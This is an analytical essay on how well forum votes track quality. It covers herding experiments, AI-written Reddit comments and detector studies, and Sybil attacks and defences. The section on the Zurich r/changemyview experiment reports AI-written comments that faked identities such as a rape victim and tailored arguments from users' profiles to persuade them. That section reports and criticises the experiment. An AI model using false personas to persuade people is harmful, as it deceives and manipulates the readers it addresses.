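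*Is Show HN Dead?* (Cnops, 2026) counted about 4,800 posts in January 2026 on Show HN, the section of Hacker News where people present things they have made. They made up 15.2% of all stories on the site. Cnops links the surge to projects that now take a single weekend, many of them "vibecoded", meaning a language model wrote the code. At busy times, a post stayed on the first page of Show HN for an estimated 2.9 hours. The share of Show HN posts that never rose above the point they started with was 37.2%, compared with 26.2% for other stories. Three years earlier, Show HN posts had done better than other stories.

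Weekend projects may be less interesting on average, which would also leave more of them without votes. But a post's time on the first page depends only on how fast new posts arrive, so good projects lose their chance of being seen just as bad ones do. Cnops lists three projects that seemed to deserve more attention.

### When growth brings its own voters

New forum members add votes as well as posts, whereas spammers add only posts. Olson (2014), in *Is reddit experiencing "upvote inflation"?*, found that daily upvotes on Reddit posts rose from about 80,000 in early 2008 to over 8 million in 2013. A chart that Olson reproduces shows that over 75% of posts were ignored between 2008 and 2010, but the share then fell to about half and stayed there. Olson's explanation is that new members brought just enough votes to offset their own posts. Upvotes were flat throughout 2013, which Olson thought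 might mark a ceiling, though one year is weak evidence for that.

Splitting the site into communities also helped Reddit grow. *Bottom-up systems at scale* (2024) counts 3,599 active communities in 2011 and 62,053 in 2020, while the average number of active users in each stayed between about 3,100 and 4,100. Splitting the site shortens the list of new posts each reader has to check, but it adds no votes. In Olson's data for August 2014, a third of the ignored posts were in smaller communities with too few voters.

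Sudden growth in a community is a harder test. Reddit used to subscribe every new user automatically to certain default communities. r/NotTheOnion, for example, had 239,805 subscribers when it became a default in May 2014 and over 3 million a year later. Regular members often dread such growth and compare it to the "Eternal September" of the 1990s, when AOL gave its customers access to the discussion network Usenet and newcomers permanently overwhelmed it.

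*Better When It Was Smaller?* (Lin, Salehi and colleagues, 2017) studied ten Reddit communities that became defaults in 2013 and 2014, using over 45 million comments. The average comment score dropped by about 0.35 points in the months around the change, then rose to 0.30 points above its original level over the following year. Comments containing complaints such as "shitpost" became slightly rarer. The communities' topics did not drift towards those of Reddit as a whole.

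This is good evidence that an influx of people need not ruin a forum. It is weaker evidence about whether each new contribution gets a fair hearing. An average score can rise because large crowds vote on the most visible comments, even if more comments get no votes. Lin and colleagues found that activity concentrated on a smaller proportion of posts as communities grew. They did not separate old members from new ones, so the recovery may partly reflect newcomers voting for what newcomers like. Reddit had also picked these communities as defaults, presumably because they were already doing well.

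Small communities may be more fragile. Lin and colleagues found that the bunching increased fastest while a community was still small, and earlier research summarised in *Nobody Wants to Work Anymore* (2022) found that sudden spikes in membership disrupt small communities more than large ones. *Super-Linear Growth and Rising Inequality in Online Social Communities* (2025) found a wider gap between occasional and heavy commenters in larger communities, even after ruling out that bigger groups simply include more unusual people.

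### What kept r/NoSleep in order

One of the ten communities was r/NoSleep, where people post original horror stories and everyone has to treat them as true. A newcomer can spoil a thread by asking whether the story really happened. The community became a default on 7 May 2014 and grew from about 240,000 subscribers to over 2 million within a year. Kiene, Monroy-Hernández and Hill (2016) interviewed writers, other members, moderators and site staff for *Surviving an "Eternal September"*, and concluded that the community had survived this growth without a major incident.

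The researchers credit preparation first. The moderators knew the surge was coming, so they recruited and trained more people beforehand, and they enforced the rules strictly. Ordinary members explained the rules to newcomers and reported and downvoted inappropriate comments. The AutoModerator software dealt with obvious violations, and a limit on how often each writer could post kept down the number of stories, according to the team's summary, published by the Community Data Science Collective, a research group.

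Interviews in a single successful community cannot show which of these measures mattered most. Lin and colleagues offer some support for strict moderation, finding that average scores were about 0.6 points higher in months when more than roughly 10% of a community's comments were deleted, which put it in the top quarter. But deleting bad comments may raise the average simply by removing low scores, and strict moderation needs moderators with the time to do it.

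The surge was also smaller than you would expect from the subscriber numbers. In Lin and colleagues' data, the number of people commenting in r/NoSleep each month jumped when it became a default but grew by only 8% over the next year. Most of the new subscribers apparently either read the stories without commenting or didn't read them.

Of these measures, the posting limit protects votes per post most directly, because it caps the number of stories each writer can submit. But it relies on each writer having one account, since a spammer with a hundred accounts can post a hundred times as much.

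## How well votes track quality, and whether voters spot AI writing

Votes can rank posts well only if voters can tell good posts from bad. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, worked out how a group's chance of reaching the right answer depends on its size and its members' judgement. His jury theorem is one of the best arguments for trusting crowds, but it also shows that when members' judgement is poor, a crowd can do much worse than one person picked at random.

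### Condorcet's jury theorem

The theorem covers a majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), it assumes that every voter has the same chance of being right, and that this chance is above 50%. It also assumes that voters err independently, so one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more or less likely. If both assumptions hold, adding voters makes the majority more reliable, and its chance of being right approaches 100%.

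On a forum, suppose that each post deserves either an upvote or a downvote. The majority is right if a good post ends up with more upvotes than downvotes, or a bad post with fewer. For an odd number of voters, n, who are each right with probability p:

> chance that the majority is right = the sum of C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ for every k above n ÷ 2

Here k is the number of voters who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of n. With three voters who are each right 60% of the time, all three are right in 21.6% of cases and exactly two in 43.2%, so the majority is right in 64.8%.

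| Each voter is right | 3 voters | 11 voters | 101 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 65% | 75% | 98% |
| 51% of the time | 51% | 53% | 58% |
| 45% of the time | 43% | 37% | 16% |

If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority of a large crowd is almost always right. At 45% accuracy, adding voters makes the result worse, and a majority of 101 voters is right only 16% of the time. Voters can do worse than chance when a wrong answer is confident and well written.

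The theorem also applies only to questions that have a correct answer, such as whether a repair will stop a tap dripping. It makes little sense to ask whether the majority was right about a joke being funny, because that arguably depends only on how many readers laugh.

### Errors that voters share

Voters can make the same mistakes without influencing one another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even people who vote in secret usually rely on some of the same evidence and ideas, so their errors are correlated. For example, if a manufacturer's manual is wrong, everyone who checks an answer against it will make the same mistake.

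Suppose that three quarters of posts are straightforward, and each voter judges them correctly 70% of the time. The other quarter are misleading, and each voter judges them correctly only 30% of the time. On average, voters are still right 60% of the time. A majority vote among 11 voters is right in about 71% of cases, compared with 75% in the table. A majority vote among 101 gets nearly all the straightforward posts right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong, so it is right in only 75% of cases, compared with 98% in the table, and a larger crowd can't do better. If the misleading share rose to 40%, that limit would fall to 60%.

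More votes therefore correct random errors but not errors that voters share. For much the same reason, the encyclopedia rejects the idea that huge groups are infallible and defends the more modest claim that larger groups tend to do better if their members face more questions they judge well than questions they judge badly.

### The effect of one early vote

On most forums, voters can also see how others have voted. In the extreme case, if 100 people copied the first voter, the 101 votes would be no better a measure of quality than the first vote alone.

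Herding is hard to measure from ordinary voting records. A comment with a high score may keep gaining votes because the score influences voters or because the comment is good. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, in *Social influence bias* (2013), separated these explanations by randomly giving some comments an artificial upvote, some an artificial downvote, and the rest neither. Their experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months on a Reddit-like news site that they could not name for legal reasons.

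An artificial upvote made the next person to see a comment 32% more likely to upvote it and raised the comment's final rating by 25% on average, MIT News reported. The 32% is a relative increase, so if one viewer in 20 would have upvoted the comment anyway, the artificial vote would raise that to about one in 15. Artificial downvotes attracted more downvotes, but they also prompted other readers to add upvotes, and the two effects cancelled out.

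The upvote might have attracted more generous voters instead of changing anyone's mind, so the researchers followed the same users over time. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, wrote that they found little sign of a change in who voted, but that groups of users did change how often they chose an upvote. Changed opinions therefore explain at least part of the effect. The team found positive herding in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, fun or general news.

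Glenski and Weninger ran a similar test on Reddit itself between September 2013 and January 2014. Every two minutes, their program picked the newest post on the site and randomly gave it an upvote, a downvote or no vote, after a delay of up to an hour. Four days later the program recorded the post's score, and the researchers subtracted their own vote from it. A second program did the same for comments under posts that were starting to become popular.

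| Effect of one random vote on the average final score | Upvote | Downvote |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on the unnamed site (Muchnik and colleagues) | +25% | No lasting change |
| Posts on Reddit (Glenski and Weninger) | +11% | −5% |
| Comments on Reddit (Glenski and Weninger) | No significant change | −37% |

The results for comments are almost opposite. The most likely reason is that the unnamed site listed comments by time, while Reddit ranked them by votes. Readers of the unnamed site still saw a downvoted comment in its usual place and could correct the vote. On Reddit, a single downvote could push a comment out of the 200 that a busy thread showed by default. Slashdot's raters likewise corrected fewer unfair downvotes on comments that had already sunk.

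The difference in ranking also affects what the upvote results show. On the unnamed site, an upvote did not move a comment to a more prominent position, so the displayed rating itself must have influenced people, which is strong evidence that voters do not judge independently. Glenski and Weninger think their upvotes worked mostly by making posts more visible. The final score would then still depend on luck, but voters need not have copied each other.

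People seem unaware that other people's votes influence their own. In an earlier survey that Glenski and Weninger cite, Reddit users said this influence was small.

Most Reddit posts ended the experiment with a score of 2 or less, whatever the program did to them, but an early upvote made a post 24.6% more likely to reach a score of 2,000. Changes of 11% or 25% are small next to the gap between a post that scores 5 and one that scores 500. Herding can easily determine which of two similar posts scores higher, but it probably can't make readers love a terrible one. This fits Stoddard's finding that the scores of posts people noticed tracked estimated quality fairly well.

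### Judging a post by its headline

Even voters who ignore a post's score may not have opened the post. Participants in the browser study by Glenski and colleagues voted on most posts without opening them, and the habit was common. Among participants who voted, 31% opened the post first for fewer than a fifth of their votes, and only 17% did so for at least four fifths. The study found no sign that the busiest voters were the least careful, although the researchers had expected them to be.

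The jury theorem assumes that voters judge independently, but people who read only the headline all rely on the same evidence. If the headline misrepresents the article, they will tend to make the same mistake, and adding more of them won't correct it. People who open the article could correct it, but they are few and have only one vote each.

Comments avoid this problem because the whole text is in front of the reader, but voters may still be unable to check whether it is right. Someone who asks how to fix a dripping tap usually doesn't know the answer, and neither do many others reading the thread. They have to go by whether the answer is clear, confident and detailed. These qualities used to be reasonable signs that the writer had taken some trouble, but a language model can produce all three even when the advice is wrong.

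### How much AI text voters meet

The best-known estimates come from AI-writing detectors, which make mistakes. In *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) ran one such detector, Fast-DetectGPT, on posts and comments from 51 large Reddit communities from 2022 to 2024. Fast-DetectGPT measures how closely a text follows the statistical patterns of a language model. The researchers counted a comment as AI-written only if the detector gave a probability of at least 99%.

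By this strict test, AI-written comments were rare in most subreddits, with occasional peaks. They reached 6.3% of the long comments in r/askscience and 7.7% in r/malefashionadvice, both in July 2023, but never more than 1.3% in r/politics. Communities about sensitive subjects, such as r/SuicideWatch, had very few. About 2% of active users wrote all the AI comments that the detector found.

The true figures are probably higher. Lowering the threshold from 99% to 95% doubled the estimate. La Cava and colleagues also cite a study by Sun and colleagues of 982,000 Reddit posts from January 2022 to July 2024. That study used a different method and put the AI-written share at about 2.5%.

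*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compared communities that offer practical advice, such as r/legaladvice and r/techsupport, with hobby communities such as r/knitting. The study scored 223,775 comments from 2021–22 and 2024–25 for AI writing. It did not find that the AI-written share of comments grew faster in the advice communities, even though people ask factual questions there. According to the more reliable detector, that share changed by about −0.5 percentage points relative to the hobby communities, with a margin of error of roughly 2.5 points. Among posts, however, the AI-written share rose 2 to 3 points more in the advice communities.

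This is reassuring about advice communities in particular, but it can't show how much AI text Reddit contains, because the comparison would have shown no difference even if AI comments had risen by ten points in both groups. When Ibrahim and Zaki tested both detectors on replies from four models, neither could reliably recognise those written by DeepSeek-V3 or GLM-5.2. The researchers also left out anything that its author had deleted or a moderator had removed, so their figures describe how much AI text remained, not how much people submitted.

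### How AI-written comments score

If voters could recognise AI writing and disliked it, AI-written comments should score lower than human ones. La Cava and colleagues tested this by comparing scores within each community and month, using only the 102 community-month pairs with at least 50 comments of each kind. For each pair, they drew 1,000 random samples of human comments, each as large as the set of AI comments. They counted a difference only if it was statistically significant in more than half of the samples.

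AI and human comments showed no consistent difference in score in 76 of the 102 community-months. AI comments scored higher in 25 of the other 26, all except r/worldnews in June 2023. Chance alone would produce at most about five differences in 102 tests, and they would not be so heavily in one direction.

AI comments had a moderate advantage in score. In r/relationship_advice, which supplied ten of the 26 cases, a randomly chosen AI comment would score higher than a randomly chosen human comment about 28 percentage points more often than it would score lower.

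The style of the comments may help explain this. Using a separate classifier, La Cava and colleagues found that AI text in support communities expressed more appreciation and emotional warmth than human text, but less factual knowledge and less shared experience. Someone writing about a painful break-up might well welcome the warmth, and so might other readers, but the researchers did not test whether the warmth explained the votes.

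There are several reasons not to read too much into the result:

- The analysis covers only comments of at least 250 tokens, the word fragments that language models process, which is a little under 200 words. That leaves out about three quarters of the comments the researchers collected, including nearly all the jokes and one-line replies.
- The comparison matched comments only by community and month. It did not allow for the topic, the author's popularity or how early the comment appeared. AI comments were also longer than the human ones, and readers may simply reward length.
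- Seven of the 26 cases come from r/teenagers, where the detector was already flagging comments in April 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. La Cava and colleagues looked at some of these early comments and found repetitive text without punctuation. They blame older text generators, but teenagers pasting the same phrase over and over seems just as likely.

Without r/teenagers, 18 cases still favour AI text and one goes against it, though more than half of those 18 come from r/relationship_advice. The safest conclusion is that votes did not push long AI-written comments down. The scores don't show whether voters failed to notice them or noticed and didn't mind. The data also ends in 2024, and language models have improved a great deal since.

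### What happens when a crowd tries to spot AI

Most voters aren't looking for AI, so they might be better at spotting it if they tried. Members of the Reddit community r/RealOrAI do try, although they judge images, video and audio rather than text. Some posters already know the answer and challenge the others to guess it. After 12 hours, a bot summarises the guesses and asks the poster for the answer.

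Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, studied 285 of these challenges. The community's overall judgement was right in 72.3% of them, while always answering "real" would have been right in 58%. Individual commenters who gave a reason for their verdict were right 66% of the time, so pooling opinions helped only a little. If commenters with 66% accuracy made independent mistakes, a majority vote of 11 would be right 87% of the time. Posts in Elmas's collection averaged 36 comments, so a shortage of opinions is unlikely to be the problem. Members probably share many of their errors, either because the same features of a picture mislead them or because they read one another's comments. Elmas did not measure how much commenters followed one another.

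Small groups gave erratic results. When Elmas counted only verdicts that came with reasons, the majority was right on 45% of posts with three such verdicts and 85% of posts with four or more. These figures are very rough because they come from 20 and 27 posts respectively.

The community was too suspicious, wrongly calling 55 of the 166 real items AI and missing 24 of the 119 AI items. Members seem to have grown more suspicious over the year. They got better at catching AI but also became more likely to call real pictures AI, and their overall accuracy did not change significantly.

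Such errors would matter more on an ordinary forum, where most posts are genuine. If 50 of 1,000 posts were AI-written and readers made errors at the same rates, they would catch 40 of the 50 but also wrongly flag about 315 of the 950 genuine posts. Nearly nine in ten flags would be false. Ordinary readers are probably less suspicious than people who visit a community to hunt for fakes, so they would wrongly flag fewer genuine posts but miss more AI-written ones.

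Tracing an item to its source, for instance with a reverse image search, provided the most useful evidence but was among the rarest kinds. Only 3.9% of the comments that gave reasons did this, yet such evidence appeared in 20.6% of the bot's summaries of whole discussions. One person who finds the original photograph can settle an argument among dozens of people about whether the hands look odd. A newly written comment usually has no original to find, so readers have to rely mostly on impressions of style.

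### The Zurich experiment on r/changemyview

People who post in r/changemyview state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their view, they award its writer a "delta". From November 2024 to March 2025, University of Zurich researchers secretly posted 1,783 AI-written comments in these debates and received 137 deltas, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. The comments also earned more than 10,000 karma, or nearly six points per comment.

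In a draft of their results, the researchers estimated that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, Live Science reported. They also wrote that users "never raised concerns" that AI might have written the comments, in a passage quoted by Future Humanism. Some readers may have had doubts and kept quiet, but there was no general outcry, even though the community banned AI-written comments and its members were used to picking arguments apart.

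The accounts had some unusual advantages, however. The researchers checked every comment by hand before posting it, although they did so to prevent harm. A separate AI program searched the profiles of the people the accounts replied to, so that it could tailor the arguments to them. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts also posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) later analysed the comments for such claims of identity and authority in *How Far Did They Go?*. A false personal story could make any argument more convincing, whoever wrote it, so the results do not show how well the AI would have done with honest arguments alone.

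The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only after it was over. They apologised for breaking the community's rules but argued that the subject's importance justified it and that disclosing the AI would have made the study impossible. The moderators called the experiment unauthorised and wrong. They pointed out that OpenAI had tested how persuasive its models were on a downloaded copy of the community's discussions, without experimenting on people without their consent. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen".

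The university at first defended the project. It gave the lead researcher a formal warning, but told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing publication would be disproportionate given the value of the findings. Retraction Watch later learned that the researchers had not followed recommendations from the university's ethics committee. A spokesperson told 404 Media that such recommendations were not legally binding, but that the committee planned stricter reviews and would consult online communities before experiments on them. Reddit made formal legal demands against the researchers, who decided not to publish.

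The moderators' objection is hard to answer. They had helped with other studies and were willing to help again if researchers asked first. The secrecy may have made the experiment more realistic, but it also meant that people who had come for an honest argument became test subjects without knowing it.

### If readers like an AI-written post

People disagree about whether upvotes for AI text mean that voting has failed. Some argue that it still works, because readers vote on what they get from a post, and a clear explanation is just as clear if a model wrote it. A commenter on Retraction Watch's article made this argument about the Zurich experiment, saying that the effect came from the words and not their source, and that everyone on Reddit uses a pseudonym anyway. On this view, hiding the author's identity is an advantage because it stops readers from marking down a good answer out of prejudice,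 such as one that a retired plumber with shaky English wrote with a model's help.

This argument is strongest for jokes and other matters of taste. If the only test of a joke is whether people laugh, a joke that makes them laugh passes.

Opponents reply that readers often care who is speaking, and would have voted differently had they known. When someone writes "I am a sexual assault survivor", the claim is part of the evidence, so if it is false, the reader has been deceived even if the comment is well written. The speaker's identity also matters in emotional support. Ibrahim and Zaki cite research by Yin, Jia and Wakslak, who found that people rate a supportive message as less helpful once they know that an AI wrote it. If so, some of the upvotes in r/relationship_advice may depend on readers believing that another person took the time to reply.

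The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, called the Zurich comments "grade A slop" because nobody had asked for them and the researchers had not disclosed that they were AI-written. This definition does not depend on quality, so a comment can be slop even if it gets many upvotes.

AI comments may also harm a community in ways that votes on individual comments don't reflect. A reader can gain something from each AI comment and still lose interest in a forum where nobody else seems to be real. Sara Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell University, asked whether people in r/changemyview would still trust that they were not talking to bots, and whether the community could serve its purpose if they didn't.

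A fair test of voting is whether voters would stand by their vote after learning how the post was produced. Many would probably stand by an upvote for a working fix to a dripping tap, but not for an invented account of a rape. By this test, voting can work for some AI posts and fail for others on the same page, because an upvote shows that readers liked a post, not that its story was true.

For factual questions, whether a comment is correct matters more than who wrote it or how popular it is. La Cava and colleagues compared the scores of AI and human comments but not their accuracy, and a delta shows only that a comment changed someone's mind. If the popular AI comments were mostly right, voters judged them well without needing to know who wrote them. But if the comments were mostly fluent and wrong, the bottom row of Condorcet's table applies, and a majority of 101 voters is less likely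 to be right than a majority of 11.

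## Fake accounts, bought votes and the share a vote can withstand

The calculations so far assumed that each voter has one account. If one person can open fifty accounts, fifty votes may reflect a single opinion, and that person may also have written the post. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack. John Douceur of Microsoft Research introduced the term in a 2002 paper, borrowing it from a book about a woman with multiple personalities.

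Douceur was writing about computer networks with no central operator. According to *The Sybil Attacks and Defenses* (Mohaisen and Kim, 2013), his paper found that a trusted authority that checks everyone's identity can eliminate fake accounts, and may be the only thing that can. It also found that requiring each account to prove it has its own resources, such as computing power, can't eliminate fakes but may make them harder to create. Most forums let people join under a pseudonym without proving who they are, so they can only try to make fakes rarer or give their votes less weight.

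An attacker may need few fake accounts because few honest people vote. According to Mohaisen and Kim, even very popular items in recommendation systems attract votes from only about 1% of honest users. At that rate, an item in a forum with 10,000 honest members would get 100 honest votes, which 101 fake accounts could outvote.

### Fake, bought and organised votes

Fake accounts are only one source of misleading votes:

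| Source of votes | Who votes | Why the votes mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Fake accounts | One party, through many accounts | One opinion counts many times |
| Bought votes | Anyone who takes payment, through real or fake accounts | The vote reflects the payment, not the post |
| Brigading | Real people who arrive as an organised group, often from another community | They may mean what they vote, but the community's own readers might disagree |
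| A first push from friends | A few real people who know the author | They may be doing a favour instead of judging the post |

Reddit's *Transparency Report* for the first half of 2023 lists brigading, which it calls "community interference", separately from vote manipulation. The difference matters when a site chooses a defence, because checking that a person is behind each account would catch many fakes but not brigaders, friends or real people who sell their votes. Brigading is also hard to define, since people who follow a link from another community and upvote what they find may simply like it.

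A ranking rule that only counts votes raises a post by the same amount whether nine upvotes come from fake accounts or from friends. Glenski and Weninger found that even a single random upvote raised the average final score of Reddit posts by 11%.

### Safety, liveness and virtual votes

Meir, Shapiro and colleagues (2020), in *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation*, worked out how many fake accounts a vote can withstand. In the simplest version of their model, people vote on whether to adopt one proposal or keep the status quo. This follows *Reality-Aware Social Choice*, in which Shapiro and Talmon (2019) argued that voters should always be able to choose the status quo. On a forum, the proposal could be to promote a post, and the status quo would be not to promote it.

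The model has fake accounts, active honest voters, and silent honest users who have an opinion but don't vote. A good voting rule should meet two requirements:

- Safety means that fakes cannot force a change. The rule promotes a post only if most honest users want that, including the silent ones.
- Liveness means that honest voters can make a change. If all the active honest voters want to promote a post, the rule promotes it, however the fakes vote.

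A rule can be perfectly safe by never promoting anything, or perfectly live by promoting everything. To meet both requirements, Meir and colleagues add virtual votes, which nobody casts, for the status quo. With five virtual votes, a post needs at least six more upvotes than downvotes to be promoted, because a tie favours the status quo. The Wilson bound has a similar effect by treating each comment as if it started with nearly four downvotes.

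Let s be the share of all accounts that are fake, and m the share that belong to silent honest users. Meir and colleagues proved that no voting rule can guarantee both safety and liveness if:

> 3s + 2m ≥ 1

This allows for the worst case, in which every silent user disagrees with the people who vote. If the active voters are instead a random sample of honest users, the limit is less strict, and no rule can guarantee both if:

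> 3s + m ≥ 1

Below these limits, the right number of virtual votes provides both guarantees. The paper gives two examples, one with 20% fake and 20% silent accounts and the other with 10% fake and 35% silent. Both come to exactly 1 under the stricter formula, so they narrowly miss the condition in the paper's own theorem.

### Why no rule can do better

The proof uses two situations that produce the same vote count but should have different results. Suppose a forum has 100 accounts, of which 5 are fake, 85 are silent and 10 are active honest voters. The active voters are a random sample, so the silent users hold the same mix of opinions. If s is the fake share of accounts (0.05) and m is the silent share (0.85), then 3s + m is exactly 1.

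| | Honest votes | Fake votes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every honest voter likes the post | 10 up | 5 down | 10 up, 5 down |
| Honest voters are evenly split | 5 up, 5 down | 5 up | 10 up, 5 down |

When every honest voter likes the post, liveness requires the rule to promote it. When honest voters are evenly split, most honest users do not want the post promoted, so safety requires the rule not to promote it. The vote totals are identical in both situations and the rule cannot distinguish fake votes from honest ones, so its decision will be wrong in one of them.

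With 15 active honest voters and 80 silent users, the conflict disappears. If all 15 upvote and the 5 fakes downvote, the total is 15 to 5. If the fakes upvoted instead, the total would be the same only if 10 honest voters upvoted and 5 downvoted, so most honest voters would still want the post promoted.

The same argument works for any numbers. Each fake can take the place of one honest supporter, and that honest voter can then be an opponent. The remaining supporters still form a majority only if the active honest voters outnumber the fakes by more than two to one. This is the condition 3s + m < 1, and it means that fakes must cast less than a third of the votes.

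If the silent users might all be opponents, the active honest voters must outnumber the silent users plus twice the fake accounts. Few forums could manage this, because even with no fake accounts, more than half of all accounts would have to vote.

| Silent honest users | Fakes must stay below this share if silent users may all disagree | Fakes must stay below this share if voters are a random sample |
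|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 20% | 20% | 26.7% |
| 40% | 6.7% | 20% |
| 50% | No guarantee possible | 16.7% |
| 80% | No guarantee possible | 6.7% |
| 95% | No guarantee possible | 1.7% |

### A forum with five fakes

In the forum with 5 fake accounts, 80 silent users and 15 active honest voters, the rule works with 5 to 9 virtual votes. It takes at least 5 to cancel out the fake votes, and with 10 or more, 15 honest upvotes could not beat the virtual votes and 5 fake downvotes combined.

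Suppose 15 honest voters and 5 fake accounts vote on a post. If 7 honest voters like it, 8 dislike it, and all 5 fakes upvote it, a simple majority would promote it by 12 votes to 8. With 5 virtual votes added against it, the post loses by 12 to 13. If all 15 honest voters like a post and the fakes downvote it, the post still wins by 15 to 10 with 5 virtual votes against it. With 10 virtual votes, the result would be a 15–15 tie, and the fakes would block a post that every honest voter wanted.

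However, a sample of 15 people can be unrepresentative by chance. If 40% of honest users like a post, a random group of 15 will contain at least 8 supporters roughly one time in five. The fake accounts can then get the post promoted despite the 5 virtual votes. With ten times as many accounts of each kind and 50 virtual votes, the chance is well below 1%. Meir and colleagues proved that this risk shrinks exponentially as the number of active honest voters grows.

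On a forum, the two-to-one ratio has to hold for each post, since someone with a hundred fake accounts can use them all on the same one. A post with ten honest votes can withstand four fake ones, but a post with two honest votes can't withstand any. A flood of junk posts leaves fewer honest votes on each post, so fake votes become more powerful even if nobody creates more fake accounts.

### Where a forum departs from the model

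The model covers whether to promote a post, while most forums rank posts against one another. Taking five points off every post's score leaves their order unchanged. Virtual votes therefore help only if posts must reach some minimum to be promoted, or if the ranking depends on the proportion of upvotes, as the Wilson bound does.

Virtual votes can also fail when posts compete. Suppose 100 accounts each choose one of two posts for a single place. Of the 79 honest users, 40 prefer a repair guide and 39 prefer an advert. The other 21 accounts are fakes that back the advert, so it leads 60 to 40. Keeping it out takes at least 60 virtual votes, but the fakes could then block any post, because their 21 votes and the 60 virtual ones would beat all 79 honest users. Meir and colleagues show that a supermajority works better here. Requiring more than 65% of the votes would stop the advert but still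 admit a post that every honest user backed.

Forum members also vote one after another, usually with the score visible. Five early fake votes can push a post to where more people see it, and herding may then add honest upvotes it would not otherwise have received. The model cannot discount those votes. The voters aren't a random sample of members either, because so few people read the new page.

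The model is too pessimistic in one respect. It requires liveness to hold even if the fakes downvote a post that honest users like, but someone promoting a product will often just upvote their own post. If fakes never downvote, honest voters need only a simple majority instead of a two-to-one majority. An attacker who wants to bury criticism would still downvote.

The site also has to choose the number of virtual votes, which means estimating how many voters are fake. Meir and colleagues suggest checking a sample of accounts. This works only if the people checking can recognise a fake, which is difficult to do from voting records.

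### Suspicious votes on Digg

*Measurement and Analysis of an Online Content Voting Network* (Zhu, 2009) examined 154 million votes cast on the original Digg between December 2004 and March 2009 by 580,228 users connected through the site's friend links. It then followed the same users for another month, during which 78% of them did not vote. If those who did vote had been a random sample of honest users, the guarantees would have failed once fakes made up a little over 7% of all accounts.

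Nearly 13% of votes followed the same user's previous vote within five seconds, and about 35% within a minute. Zhu points out that this leaves no time to find and read an article, and suspects that some of these votes came from scripts or from people trying to raise their profile. But many could be careless votes, since people often vote on posts without opening them. Someone could also read several articles and then vote on them all together.

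Some stories received a large share of their votes from accounts that joined the day the story appeared. Many accounts that registered at around the same time also had usernames that differed only in the digits at the end. Zhu declined to treat these patterns as evidence of Sybil attacks. That seems fair, since an author who asked friends to join and vote could also cause a burst of new accounts, though the matching usernames are harder to explain innocently.

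Every story that reached the front page during the extra month had at least 15 votes beforehand. About 20,000 other stories received at least 15 votes but never reached it, including one with 1,936. Digg's rule was secret, but it evidently did not depend on the number of votes alone, so 15 fake accounts would probably not have been enough to get a story onto the front page. Zhu found that the speed of voting mattered and that Digg seemed to block some advertising and phishing stories however many votes they had.

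A few prominent users had far more influence. Each of the 100 most successful voters had voted for between 14% and 35% of the month's front-page stories before those stories got there. Between 24% and 45% of these users' votes on stories that were not yet popular went to stories that later reached the front page, although fewer than 2% of all submissions did. This doesn't prove that their votes caused the promotions, because they may have been good at spotting popular stories or have voted when promotion was already close. But most of them had large followings, which Zhu thinks explains their influence, and removing fake accounts would not have reduced it.

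### Limiting votes through a trust network

The limits that Meir and colleagues describe apply to rules that treat every account alike. A site that knows more about its accounts can give less weight to the suspicious ones. SumUp, which Nguyen Tran and colleagues at New York University presented in 2009, does this with a network of links between users who trust one another.

SumUp starts from a trusted account and collects votes along the trust links between users. Links close to that account can carry many votes, but those further out can carry only one each. Suppose an attacker creates 1,000 fakes that all trust one another, and three honest users far from the trusted account have each linked to one of them. All the fake votes have to pass through those three links, so at most about three votes count. Creating another 1,000 fakes wouldn't help the attacker, who would have to persuade more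 honest users to link to them. SumUp also reduces the influence of links that repeatedly carry votes for content users report as bad.

Tran and colleagues applied SumUp to Digg's voting records and reported strong evidence of attacks on many popular stories. Their conclusion is firmer than Zhu's, but it rests on the assumption that many votes arriving through few links are probably fake. A close group of friends with few links to the rest of the site could produce a similar pattern.

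Mohaisen and Kim identify two assumptions behind defences of this kind:

- Honest users must form one well-connected network, with no large groups joined by only a few links. A forum that consists of many separate communities may not fit this description, and a small hobby community could lose genuine votes.
- Attackers must find it hard to get links from honest users. This depends on how carefully people choose whom to trust. On Digg, only 39% of links were mutual, compared with between 62% and 100% on other social networks of the time. Zhu saw this as an advantage, because it suggested that Digg users did not automatically link back to anyone who linked to them.

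New members have no trusted links, so their votes count for little at first. Bought votes are a problem too, because a real person who sells a vote may have plenty of real friends. Many forums also have no trust network to use. Reddit members, for example, mostly follow communities and often know nothing about the people they talk to.

### Weighing votes by karma or coins

Zhu tried a different use of Digg's links. PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, gives an account a high value if other accounts with high values link to it. Zhu added up the PageRank values of each story's voters instead of counting their votes. Some unpromoted stories had more votes than any front-page story, but they did not stand out by this measure. Their votes had come mostly from users with few followers, who may have been fake accounts or ordinary people who just read the news and voted.

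Such weighting gives even more influence to the users who already had the most. To stop them abusing it, Zhu suggested that a user's weight could rise slowly with good behaviour and fall sharply after spam votes, for example by rising one point a week but halving after an offence. This would punish obvious abuse, but a prominent user could still occasionally do favours for friends with little risk.

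A site without friend links could weight votes by karma instead. If a new account's vote counted for a tenth of an established member's, 50 new fake accounts would have the influence of five established members. But karma measures how much readers liked someone's posts, not whether that person votes honestly. The AI-written comments in the Zurich experiment earned plenty of karma. Earning karma used to take a person's time, but if software can write comments that people upvote, one party can build up many trusted accounts at once, and karma weighting would then give their votes more influence.

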